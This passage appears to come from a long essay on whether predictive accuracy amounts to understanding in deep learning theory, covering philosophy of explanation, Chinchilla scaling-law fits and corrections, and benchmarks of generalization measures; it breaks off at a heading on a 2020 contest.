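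In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson uses de Regt's distinction between understanding a theory and understanding a phenomenon. Someone can fully understand an incorrect theory. De Regt separates both from the feeling of understanding, which people can have when they understand nothing. Thompson also points out that standards of intelligibility change and that a preference for simple theories may lead scientists away from the truth if the truth is complicated. Neural networks are becoming more intelligible as researchers develop better tools for studying them. A theory of generalization that only a few specialists can use today might therefore be standard training for students in twenty years.

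Chirimuuta argues that accuracy and understanding now trade off in some parts of neuroscience. Her case studies cover models of what cells compute in the visual system and in the motor cortex, which controls movement. The older models were mostly linear, and scientists could often draw a simple circuit that would behave as the model did. Newer models use neural networks and are far more accurate, because a network can approximate almost any mathematical function. That flexibility also makes them hard to understand, because the function a network ends up with is spread across its connection weights, where nobody can read it.

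She does not claim that this holds for all modelling, and it doesn't. Newton's physics improved both prediction and understanding. So did Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the electrical pulse in a nerve cell, an example The Transmitter gives. More opaque methods also don't always predict better. In Chen and colleagues' alignment forecasting test, a simple statistical formula had a better Brier score than a large language model. But if training outcomes depend on many small interacting causes, the most accurate forecasters may well be the ones nobody can understand, and a benchmark that rewards only accuracy would push researchers towards them.

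### An oracle for training runs

De Regt and Dennis Dieks imagined an oracle that makes perfect predictions but gives no idea of how it arrives at them. They would not count it as a scientific theory. Suppose there were such an oracle for neural networks. Given the full specification of a training run, including the data, the architecture and the random seed, it would return every training outcome and have a skill score of 1 on any benchmark.

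On Hempel's account, the researcher has predictions but no explanations, because the oracle supplies no laws. On de Regt's account, the researcher doesn't understand anything yet either. Woodward's account allows for some understanding, because the researcher could enter the insecure-code run and then its controls, and learn from the answers what Betley and colleagues learned by running the experiments. With enough questions, the researcher could map how misalignment depends on every setting. But they would still have to find the general pattern themselves, and they would learn nothing about the network's internal steps unless the oracle could also predict the effects of changing those steps.

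Training a network and seeing how it generalizes is slow and expensive, but it gives the right answer every time. If perfect accuracy were enough for understanding, anyone with a large enough computer would already understand generalization. A forecast is impressive when the forecaster needs much less than the full run to make it. The Transmitter makes a related argument about compression, that a good theory describes a large body of observations briefly enough for people to run it in their heads. The usual scores don't measure how much information or computation a forecaster needed.

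According to Alison Hills's account of understanding, which Beisbart summarizes, someone who understands why an event happened can put the explanation in their own words. They can infer the event from the facts that explain it, infer what would have happened if those facts had been slightly different, and infer the explanation from the event. The oracle's user can look up what would have happened, but if told that a model had become misaligned, they couldn't say why.

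Even someone with an oracle that perfectly predicts the result of any training run could use an explanation to decide which runs to enter. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas proposes that explanation is a cognitive tool that helps people generate new predictions, but she does not return to the view that explanation and prediction have the same structure. For example, someone searching for harmless-looking datasets that cause misalignment can't try every possible dataset, but with an explanation of emergent misalignment they would know where to start.

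### Opacity or weak evidence

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main limit on understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to model. On her view, the oracle doesn't fail as a source of understanding mainly because nobody can see inside it, though that may seem to be the reason.

Sullivan's main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of actor occupy a grid, and any actor with more than 70% of its neighbours of the other type moves to the nearest free space, until nobody wants to move. The grid ends up segregated, even though every actor would have been content with only 30% of its neighbours being of its own type. Schelling used coins on a board, and other people have programmed the model in many ways. Understanding segregation doesn't require knowing which version produced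 the result, but it does require evidence that real people move because of such preferences. Without that evidence, the model shows only how segregation could arise. Sullivan notes that limited evidence came many years later, and that the model then explained more, although its workings were no clearer than before.

She applies the same reasoning to neural networks, such as one that uses medical records to predict diseases including schizophrenia and severe diabetes. She argues that the network's opacity doesn't in itself prevent doctors from learning about disease from it.

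Critics have replied that a neural network isn't much like Schelling's model, because Schelling chose rules simple enough for people to reason about, whereas training sets a network's rules and nobody can state them. Sullivan also compares opaque models to a program that computes factorials by a method its user doesn't know. That ignorance is harmless only because the user knows exactly which function the program computes. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, researchers know the right answers for the 70,000 labelled images in a standard dataset, but there are about 10²³⁶ possible images of that size, even if each pixel is only black or white. Heat maps that highlight the pixels behind an answer don't show which function the network computes, because each one applies only to one image and others very similar to it. On this view, Sullivan is right only if "understanding" means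 learning something about a subject rather than knowing why something happens.

Beisbart tries to reconcile the two sides. He argues that a network can give scientists an understanding of why an event happened only if it contains an explanation that they accept for good reasons and can reason with. Usually they don't know whether the network contains an explanation. One of his examples is a set of 32 networks whose weather forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European centre, although the developers had used almost no meteorology to build them. A forecaster who relies on their output may know that it will rain without knowing why. But Beisbart agrees that scientists can discover explanations by using such networks as instruments in a longer investigation.

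All of them would agree that a record of accurate predictions isn't enough, and Sullivan's proposal suggests what else to check. For example, an AI forecaster might learn to expect misalignment whenever a dataset's file name contains the word "insecure". It might do well on past experiments, since researchers usually give files descriptive names, but renaming the files would reveal that it relied on them. A forecaster that passed many such checks would provide better evidence about what drives generalization, even if nobody could read its parameters. To learn why the features it relies on matter, researchers would still have to study the trained networks or develop a theory.

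### The same dispute in statistics

Leo Breiman described a similar division among statisticians in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs. Members of the "data modelling" culture assume a form for what happens in the box, such as a linear equation with random noise, then estimate its coefficients and interpret them. Those in the "algorithmic modelling" culture treat the box as unknown and look for any function that predicts the outputs, judging it by its accuracy on new data. Breiman thought nearly all statisticians belonged to the first culture and that this had led them to draw conclusions about their models instead of about nature. He argued that there is little reason to trust conclusions drawn from a model's coefficients if the model predicts poorly.

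Leo Breiman, who argued for judging models by their predictive accuracy, acknowledged a problem with this approach. Many different models can predict almost equally well while giving different accounts of which inputs matter, so accuracy often can't settle which account is right. In a published comment on Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox added that people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if fewer medical X-rays were used.

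Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) shows mathematically why the best model for one purpose may not be the best for the other. The expected squared error of a prediction is

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

When data are scarce, a model with the wrong form can predict better than one with the correct form. A model's expected squared error is the sum of the noise, the square of its bias, and its variance. Noise is variation that no model could predict, bias is the model's average error from having the wrong form, and variance is how much its predictions would change if someone fitted it to a different sample. A statistician who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while one who wants to predict cares only about the total. Suppose the noise is 4. With few data, a model of the correct form has no bias but a variance of 9, so its expected error is 13. A simpler,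 incorrect model has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, so its expected error is 4 + 2² + 1 = 9. The incorrect model predicts better on average, but with much more data the correct one would. Which model does better in a benchmark of training forecasts could similarly depend on how many past runs the forecasters have to learn from.

### Usual conditions, interventions and known limits

Cox's objection and the barometer suggest that "predictive accuracy" covers several different abilities.

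Passive forecasting means predicting new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones, and correlations are enough for it. Interventional forecasting means predicting what will happen when someone changes one feature independently of the other causes of the outcome. This requires knowing, or having guessed correctly, which features affect the outcome.

Because developers' choices follow habits, a forecaster can predict the outcomes of their training runs without being able to predict the effect of changing a setting. Suppose that the developers in some archive usually fine-tune large models at low learning rates (the learning rate controls how much each step changes the parameters), and that large models become misaligned more often. A forecaster could then predict misalignment from the learning rate, and would do well on the next run added to the archive. But if a researcher lowered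 the learning rate for a small model, the forecaster would wrongly expect more misalignment. A benchmark for forecasting the effects of interventions would therefore have to set the learning rate at random.

Understanding also requires knowing where one's own forecasts will fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the limits of a generalization with a spring. Its force is proportional to its extension within a certain range, but it breaks if someone stretches it too far. A person who has only measured short extensions can predict others like them almost perfectly without knowing where the pattern ends. Researchers fit scaling laws to small training runs and extend them to larger ones, so the question of where the pattern ends arises there too.

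People who know why a forecast works can often tell when it won't. Someone who knows that a barometer measures the air around it won't expect a storm when the reading drops in an aircraft cabin. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, the rapid repair depended on the safe answers being longer than the risky ones. A forecaster who knew this could have warned that the repair might fail when the lengths matched.

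A benchmark could score this ability by asking forecasters how likely each of their forecasts is to miss by more than a stated amount. Calibration alone would be too easy to achieve, because a forecaster could give their average rate of bad misses every time without knowing which forecasts to distrust. Even a good score wouldn't require much understanding, because a forecaster could learn from past mistakes that errors are larger on unfamiliar kinds of data. Distrusting forecasts about such data would catch many failures, but it would help less when a case looks familiar and differs only in the feature that matters, as the two versions of the repair experiment did.

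## Scaling laws and other fitted regularities

A fitted regularity is a pattern that researchers estimate from past runs and extend to new ones, without explaining why it holds. The best-known examples in machine learning are scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers use them to choose the size of models they can afford to train only once. Scaling laws are the strongest example of forecasting that came before explanation, because their predictions have often been accurate and nobody yet knows why the formulas take the form they do.

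### The formula and a worked forecast

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If a is 0.35, for example, doubling the model's size reduces A/N^a by about 22%.

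A developer chooses N and D but has to fit the other five numbers to measured losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a computer searches for the best values from each starting point on a grid (4,500 points for this formula) and keeps the result that matches the losses most closely.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs. The largest of the original models had a little over 16 billion parameters. Suppose a developer wants to forecast the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, the forecast is

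L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658
≈ 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

The formula can also be used to choose a model's size. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest when making the model 1% larger would reduce it as much as adding 1% more text, which happens when aA/N^a = bB/D^b. For the budget in this example, the best choice is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget when a and b are nearly equal. This is the origin of a common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimizes only the training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers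 often train smaller models for much longer because they are cheaper to run afterwards.

### Why two good fits gave different advice

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published influential scaling laws for language models. They concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. The difference grows with computation, so that at a thousand times the computation, Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 implies a model about 155 times larger, while Hoffmann's exponent of about 0.5 implies one about 32 times larger.

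Developers had largely followed Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues forecast that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of Gopher's training compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the exam-style questions in MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. In 2021, the average prediction from 73 forecasters was that the best model would reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla.

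This advance forecast succeeded, but it was less precise than it may seem. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text, so size and training length weren't the only changes. Since they didn't train a 40-billion-parameter model, the test couldn't show which end of their range was right.

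They suspected that Kaplan's error came from the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of length. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They started from a set-up close to Kaplan's and corrected it step by step. The table gives their results on one body of web text. The exponent describes how fast the best model size grows with computation, and R² measures the fit.

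| Set-up | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer out of their count of computation, which understated the total by about 10% for the larger models but by about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models had to train for longer than would otherwise have been best to get past it, which inflated the amount of text they seemed to need and made the best model size appear to grow too steeply with computation. Every training step also used about half a million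 tokens, so when total computation was small, the best models took only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning-rate decay was the cause, but it made little difference, and the final set-up matched their law without it. Their advice was therefore right, though their explanation of why Kaplan's had been different was largely wrong. The explanation is still not settled everywhere. *Agentic Large Language Models*, for example, attributes the difference to Kaplan's use of the early part of training runs.

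The most misleading set-up in the table has the highest R², and its 95% confidence interval for the exponent, 0.82 to 0.85, is far from 0.5. The interval reflects only the noise in these runs, so it can't show whether a warm-up that suits a large model also suits one a hundred times smaller. Kaplan's law reasonably described models that developers trained in Kaplan's way, so it could have scored well on passive forecasts of similar runs, but it failed as advice because developers could change how they trained.

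### Errors in Hoffmann's fit

Hoffmann's team estimated the best model size by three methods, and the one based on the fitted formula disagreed with the other two. To find out why, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart, and found that the original constants fitted these data poorly. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The original paper also worsened the fit by rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a typical run.

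The original paper's confidence interval for how fast the best model size grows with computation, 0.454 to 0.455, had been a warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the original team had probably done fewer than 500.

Applying both sets of constants to Gopher and Chinchilla shows how much the mistake matters:

| | Original constants (unrounded) | Refitted constants |
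|---|---|---|
| Forecast loss for Gopher | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Forecast loss for Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Best size for Chinchilla's budget | 41 billion | 73 billion |

Both versions of the formula correctly favour Chinchilla, but their estimates of the best model size differ widely. At this budget, the original constants imply a 41-billion-parameter model trained on about 59 tokens per parameter (Besiroglu and colleagues give about 70), and the refitted ones imply a 73-billion-parameter model trained on about 18. Yet according to the refitted formula, training the smaller model would give a loss only about 0.003 above the best possible. The loss hardly changes near the best size, so a formula can forecast loss accurately and still be far off about the best size. A benchmark that scored only forecasts of loss would therefore give little credit for getting the size right, even though the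 larger model costs much more to run.

More recent work has tested how well such formulas extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that Hoffmann's formula describes the whole original dataset well. But when the researchers fitted it to runs that used less computation and forecast runs that used more, the forecasts got worse as the gap widened. *Skaling* (2026) compares rival formulas. On one dataset, two versions of Hoffmann's formula both had an R² of 0.995, but one had about three times the other's error on the farthest extrapolations.

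The constants also depend on choices that have little to do with the networks. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that fitting the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself gives different constants from the same runs. The constants also vary with the kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies diffusion models, which generate text by gradually filling in a noisy or masked passage instead of writing from left to right. The exponents were similar, but the best models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Hoffmann's law recommends. How well the law fitted ordinary language models didn't show which parts of it would carry over to diffusion models.

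### From loss to performance on tasks

Even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we might not be able to predict how well it will do on a task. In Lourie's 2025 study, loss and task performance were predictably related on only 39% of the tasks.

A year before Lourie's study, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto were more optimistic in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard tests and found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation. Using such factors, they could predict GPT-4's performance on complex tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. But these forecasts start from a finished model's scores on simpler tests. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet would also require predicting those scores from the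 planned computation. Ruan and colleagues found a close relationship between computation and scores within each family of models, but many families have only a few sizes, and a straight line often fits three points well.

Two studies of perplexity seem to contradict each other about whether loss predicts the results of fine-tuning. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with lower perplexity is better at predicting text. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, continued the training of a one-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways. They fine-tuned each version on several tasks and checked, for all 1,225 pairs of versions, whether the one with lower perplexity before fine-tuning did better afterwards. On commonsense reasoning, this prediction was wrong for 69.4% of pairs, which is worse than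 chance. A better indicator, wrong for 31.3% of pairs, was how well each version answered questions about retrieved documents after seeing five examples.

By contrast, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that perplexity predicted the rankings of some models well. They fine-tuned 61 models on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the rankings afterwards with an average Kendall's tau of 0.78. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 11% of pairs were in the wrong order. Zeng's result is about −0.39 on the same scale. For instruction-tuned models, the average was 0.51, with about 25% of pairs in the wrong order. The researchers left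 Google's Gemma models out of the perplexity comparison because their software measured those models' perplexity unreliably.

Much of the difference comes from what varied between the models. Zhang's ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, while Zeng's were all the same size. Large models tend to have lower perplexity and to do better after fine-tuning, so perplexity can rank models well simply by reflecting their size. Among Zhang's models after fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in benchmark scores, and this factor rose with the amount of computation used in training. Ranking the models by training computation alone might have put many of them in the right order, so it would be a useful baseline. Models with similar results are also harder to rank. In Zeng's study, the better indicators were right about half the time on the fifth of pairs with the closest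 results, and about 90% of the time on the fifth that differed most.

Similarity between the models would make perplexity uninformative, but it wouldn't make it worse than chance. One reason it was worse is that Zeng and colleagues trained their models in seven different ways. Some learned to predict the next word, while others learned to fill in deleted passages. The second group scored worse on ordinary perplexity, which measures only next-word prediction, but often did better after fine-tuning. When the researchers measured perplexity on filling in deleted passages instead, the error on commonsense reasoning fell to about 30%.

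Their published data suggest that the learning rate was another reason. Under each of the seven methods, the model with the highest learning rate had worse next-word perplexity than the one with the lowest, but a better commonsense score after fine-tuning. Always picking the model with *worse* perplexity would have been right 69.4% of the time, slightly more often than using the retrieved-documents test. The same rule would have failed badly on Zhang's base models. Perplexity was informative in both studies, but a forecaster who didn't know what had varied between the models couldn't tell whether lower perplexity predicted better or worse results.

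### The comparison with Kepler and Boyle

Defenders of scaling laws can reply that science often works this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026), which proposes learning mechanics, points out that many physical laws, including Kepler's and Boyle's, began as regularities in data. Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, and Newton derived this from gravity almost 70 years later. Boyle's law, that a gas's pressure is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature, also came long before scientists explained it by the motion of molecules. Scientists had good reason to take both laws seriously before they could explain them.

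The comparison shows that a fitted regularity can be a valuable step towards an explanation, but people remember Kepler's and Boyle's laws partly because explanations followed. In the eighteenth century, astronomers had a simple formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, now called Bode's law. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, its distance was within about 2% of the formula's prediction, and Ceres, discovered in 1801, also fitted well. An astronomer in 1801 who judged by successful forecasts alone would have had good reason to trust Bode's law, but it put Neptune, discovered in 1846, almost 30% too far from the Sun.

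Scaling laws have much better support than Bode's law had. They rest on hundreds of runs, and researchers can add more when they can afford to, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. But the known laws may make neural networks look more regular than they are. Simon and colleagues themselves caution that most large-scale measurements of networks follow no simple law, or at least don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

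### Deriving the exponents

Newton's derivation of Kepler's law showed that the constant of proportionality depends on the mass of the central body, so Jupiter's moons follow the same law with a different constant. It also showed that the planets deviate slightly from their ellipses because they attract one another. Similarly, the molecular explanation of Boyle's law showed that the law would fail in dense gases, where the molecules' size and mutual attraction matter.

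According to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance from properties of the data and the architecture across realistic settings. They cite 2026 work by Cagnetta and colleagues as progress toward this and list several candidate explanations.

One candidate explanation, which they credit to Sharma and Kaplan among others, concerns the dimension of the data. In a simplified version, the inputs vary in only d independent ways, even if recording them takes thousands of numbers. The network divides the inputs into a number of regions proportional to N and uses a linear approximation in each, so the width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). The error of a linear approximation is proportional to the square of the width, and the extra loss is proportional to the square of the error. The size term therefore falls as N^(−4/d). The refitted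 exponent of 0.3478 would mean that d is about 11.5.

If the exponent is the only evidence for the value of d, the explanation is self-evidencing in Hempel's sense. We could use it to forecast the exponent only if we could measure d from the text before training any models.

Another candidate explanation assumes that predicting text takes many separate skills, some needed much more often than others. Larger networks learn more of them, starting with the most common, and the remaining loss comes from the ones they haven't learned. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, the loss will also follow a power law in network size.

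These two explanations lead to the same kind of curve, so fitting the curve more accurately can't decide between them. Changing the data could. If rare skills became more common in the text while the dimension of the data stayed the same, the exponent should change on the skills account but not on the dimension account. A benchmark that included such changes would favor the right explanation.

The diffusion results fit the idea that the data largely determine the exponents, since a different kind of model had similar exponents but needed much more text. But this is only one comparison, and Simon and colleagues note that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimizer. If they do, measuring the text wouldn't be enough to predict the exponents.

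A theorist who derives a scaling law also has to state the assumptions behind it. Deriving how loss depends on size would probably require assuming that every model trains about as well as its size allows. If Kaplan and colleagues had used such a derivation in 2020, they would have had a reason to check whether a warm-up of 1.6 billion tokens was right for their smallest models.

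## Contests to predict the generalization gap

Theorists have also tried to predict the generalization gap, which is a network's extra error on new data compared with its training data. They started by proving theorems, later began to judge those theorems by how well they predicted the gap in real networks, and in 2020 some of them held an open contest to predict it. This part of the field has used predictive accuracy to judge theories of generalization for longer than any other.

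### Networks that fit random labels

The work responded to an experiment that the existing theory couldn't explain. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network, with about 1.6 million parameters and only 50,000 training images, correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. The researchers then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the network again. It still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. The gap between training and test accuracy had grown from 14 percentage points to 90, although the architecture, number of parameters, learning rule and settings were the same.

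The classical account is that a network generalizes because it can represent only a limited set of functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network that limited would have failed to fit random labels, so its error would have been high on the training images too. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of the number in their network.

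Regularization, the use of techniques that discourage overfitting, didn't explain the result either. Adding two such techniques raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network had generalized well without them.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experiment shows that the architecture alone usually isn't enough to explain generalization, and that a useful explanation must also draw on the data, the trained parameters or the way training searches for them.

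### How a true bound can predict nothing

A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the gap. A typical one states that, with a probability of at least 95% over the random choice of training data,

gap ≤ C/√n

where n is the number of training examples and C measures the network's complexity. In classical bounds, C depends on what the network could represent and not on what it learned. One classical measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the network could label in every possible way. Another is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network could fit random labels.

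A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples is the same for both of Zhang's training runs. The gap was 90 points with random labels, so the bound must be at least 90 points for the run with correct labels too, where the gap was 14.

Many bounds are true but vacuous, which means that they allow any gap. For example, one classical bound is proportional to the network's depth times its width, divided by the square root of the number of training examples. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, the bound is about 21 if we ignore the constant. But error rates run from 0 to 1, so the gap can never be more than 1.

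The blog post *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* objects that a bound isn't a scientific theory, because mathematicians check it by reading the proof and no experiment could refute it. The usual defence is that a bound can be far too high and still rank networks correctly, in which case we could learn something from C about why some networks generalize better than others. Researchers can test that claim, and most of the work described below does so in some form.

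Some PAC-Bayes bounds do better than this. The researcher chooses a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data, and the bound grows as training moves further from it. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to get informative bounds for networks that recognize handwritten digits, though only for versions with random noise in their parameters. Other theorists try to calculate the test error exactly in simplified models instead of bounding it.

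### Nagarajan and Kolter's argument

After Zhang's experiment, theorists replaced the number of parameters in their bounds with quantities measured on the trained network, such as how far the parameters had moved from their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked how these bounds change with the amount of training data. In their main experiment, multiplying the data by ten cut the test error to about 37% of its previous value but made the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds were therefore wrong about both the size of the gap and the direction in which it changes with more data. This problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

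Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the method of proof behind nearly all these bounds. Such a proof must show that, on a typical dataset, every network in some set has nearly the same error as on new data. It can exclude a small share of unusual datasets, say 5%, but it must exclude the same ones for every network.

To show how this goes wrong, they built a task with two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network learned to tell which sphere a new random point was on with high accuracy. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and relabeled it to match. The network misclassified these points because its decision boundary bulged around every training point. Random new points almost never land in a bulge, since there is so much room in 1,000 dimensions.

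Each trained network therefore has its own bad dataset. This dataset is as likely to come up in random sampling as the one the network trained on, so a proof can't exclude every network's bad dataset without excluding far more than 5% of all datasets. If a network has an error of 2% on new data and 100% on a bad dataset that the proof still covers, the bound must be at least 98 points. This holds even if the theorist considers only the networks that training produces, all of which have a test error of 2% or less.

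The paper acknowledges that its argument applies to specially constructed tasks and doesn't rule out that uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization. Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that ordinary deep networks have the same kind of bulges. But their finding that bounds grow with the amount of training data doesn't depend on the conjecture, and nobody would have noticed this growth by comparing networks trained on the same amount of data.

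### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested the claim that bounds can at least rank networks. They collected more than 40 complexity measures, some from theorems and others from earlier experiments, and trained more than 10,000 networks. For the main set, they varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values for each, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained every network to about the same low training loss, because differences in training loss could otherwise have indicated which networks would generalize better.

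The simplest score was Kendall's tau, which compares a measure's ranking of the networks with their ranking by actual gap. But a measure can get a good tau by coincidence. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in these experiments, so a measure that tracked only depth and guessed between networks of equal depth would have a tau of 0.362. The researchers therefore added a controlled version, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages the results over all seven settings. The depth measure scored 0.11 on this version.

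They also used a conditional test. If a measure is related to the gap only because some setting affects both, it should not help predict the gap once we know that setting. For every choice of up to two settings, the test takes their values as known and calculates the fraction by which the measure reduces the remaining uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap. The measure's score is the lowest of these fractions.

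| Measure | Tau | Controlled tau | Conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| True gap plus random error | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |

The spectral bound, which depends on how much each layer of the network can stretch its input, put about 77% of pairs in the wrong order, so networks that the theory predicted would generalize worse usually generalized better. Gradient noise is how much the parameter changes computed from different batches of examples vary. Sharpness did best, putting about 74% of pairs in the right order. It is high when changes that are small relative to the size of the parameters are enough to raise the training error to 10%.

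The last row of the table shows a weakness in all three tests. It is the true gap with a random error of about two percentage points added, which the researchers included for comparison. This measure has the highest score on the conditional test but explains nothing, because it is made from the gap itself. The conditional test can rule out some coincidences, but it can't distinguish a cause of good generalization from an effect of it. Jiang and colleagues describe their controlled score as only a small step towards identifying causes.

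### Scoring measures by their worst case

A year later, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to averaging a measure's accuracy across different kinds of change to a network. A measure that is always right about nine kinds of change and always wrong about a tenth is right 90% of the time on average. But a theory that is always wrong about the effect of adding a layer, for example, is seriously flawed. The paper argued that a theory is only as strong as its worst prediction within the range of cases it is supposed to cover.

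They tested 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. They trained ten networks of each configuration and compared configurations that differed in one respect, such as having three layers instead of two. They left out comparisons in which the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 changes in width. Every measure got the effect of at least one change wrong every time, so judged by its worst result, no measure did better than chance.

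Some measures still worked in narrower cases. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of adding training data. Measures based on parameter size did best on changes in learning rate, and some PAC-Bayes measures did well in many of the comparisons involving depth or width. For some small networks, several bounds wrongly grew with the amount of data. Worst-case scoring detected this failure automatically, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter had found it through a special investigation.

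Worst-case scoring also has a problem, because almost any theory will fail somewhere if researchers test enough cases. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have a limited scope, and they use the failures to find where it ends. For example, when network depth changed, one PAC-Bayes measure failed almost only on CIFAR-10 and not on photographs of house numbers.

They illustrate the issue with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. One bound on its error is proportional to the size of its weights and can be informative for classifiers trained normally. But multiplying all the weights by ten after training makes the bound ten times larger without changing any classification. Training gives the weights a size that reflects how easy the data were to separate, and rescaling them afterwards breaks that relationship.

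Testing a network on held-out data predicts its error on further data of the same kind better than any theory does, but the result applies only to that network and that kind of data. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore want theories that depend on fewer details, even if they are somewhat less precise.

The choice of networks also affects which measures look good. Jiang's team had found measures that predicted the effect of depth well on CIFAR-10, but in Dziugaite's experiments no measure predicted it much better than chance, even on average. Unlike Dziugaite's networks, most of Jiang's used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *Position* (2025) argued that many measures are fragile, because small changes to training can alter them substantially while barely affecting the network's performance.

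### The 2020 contest

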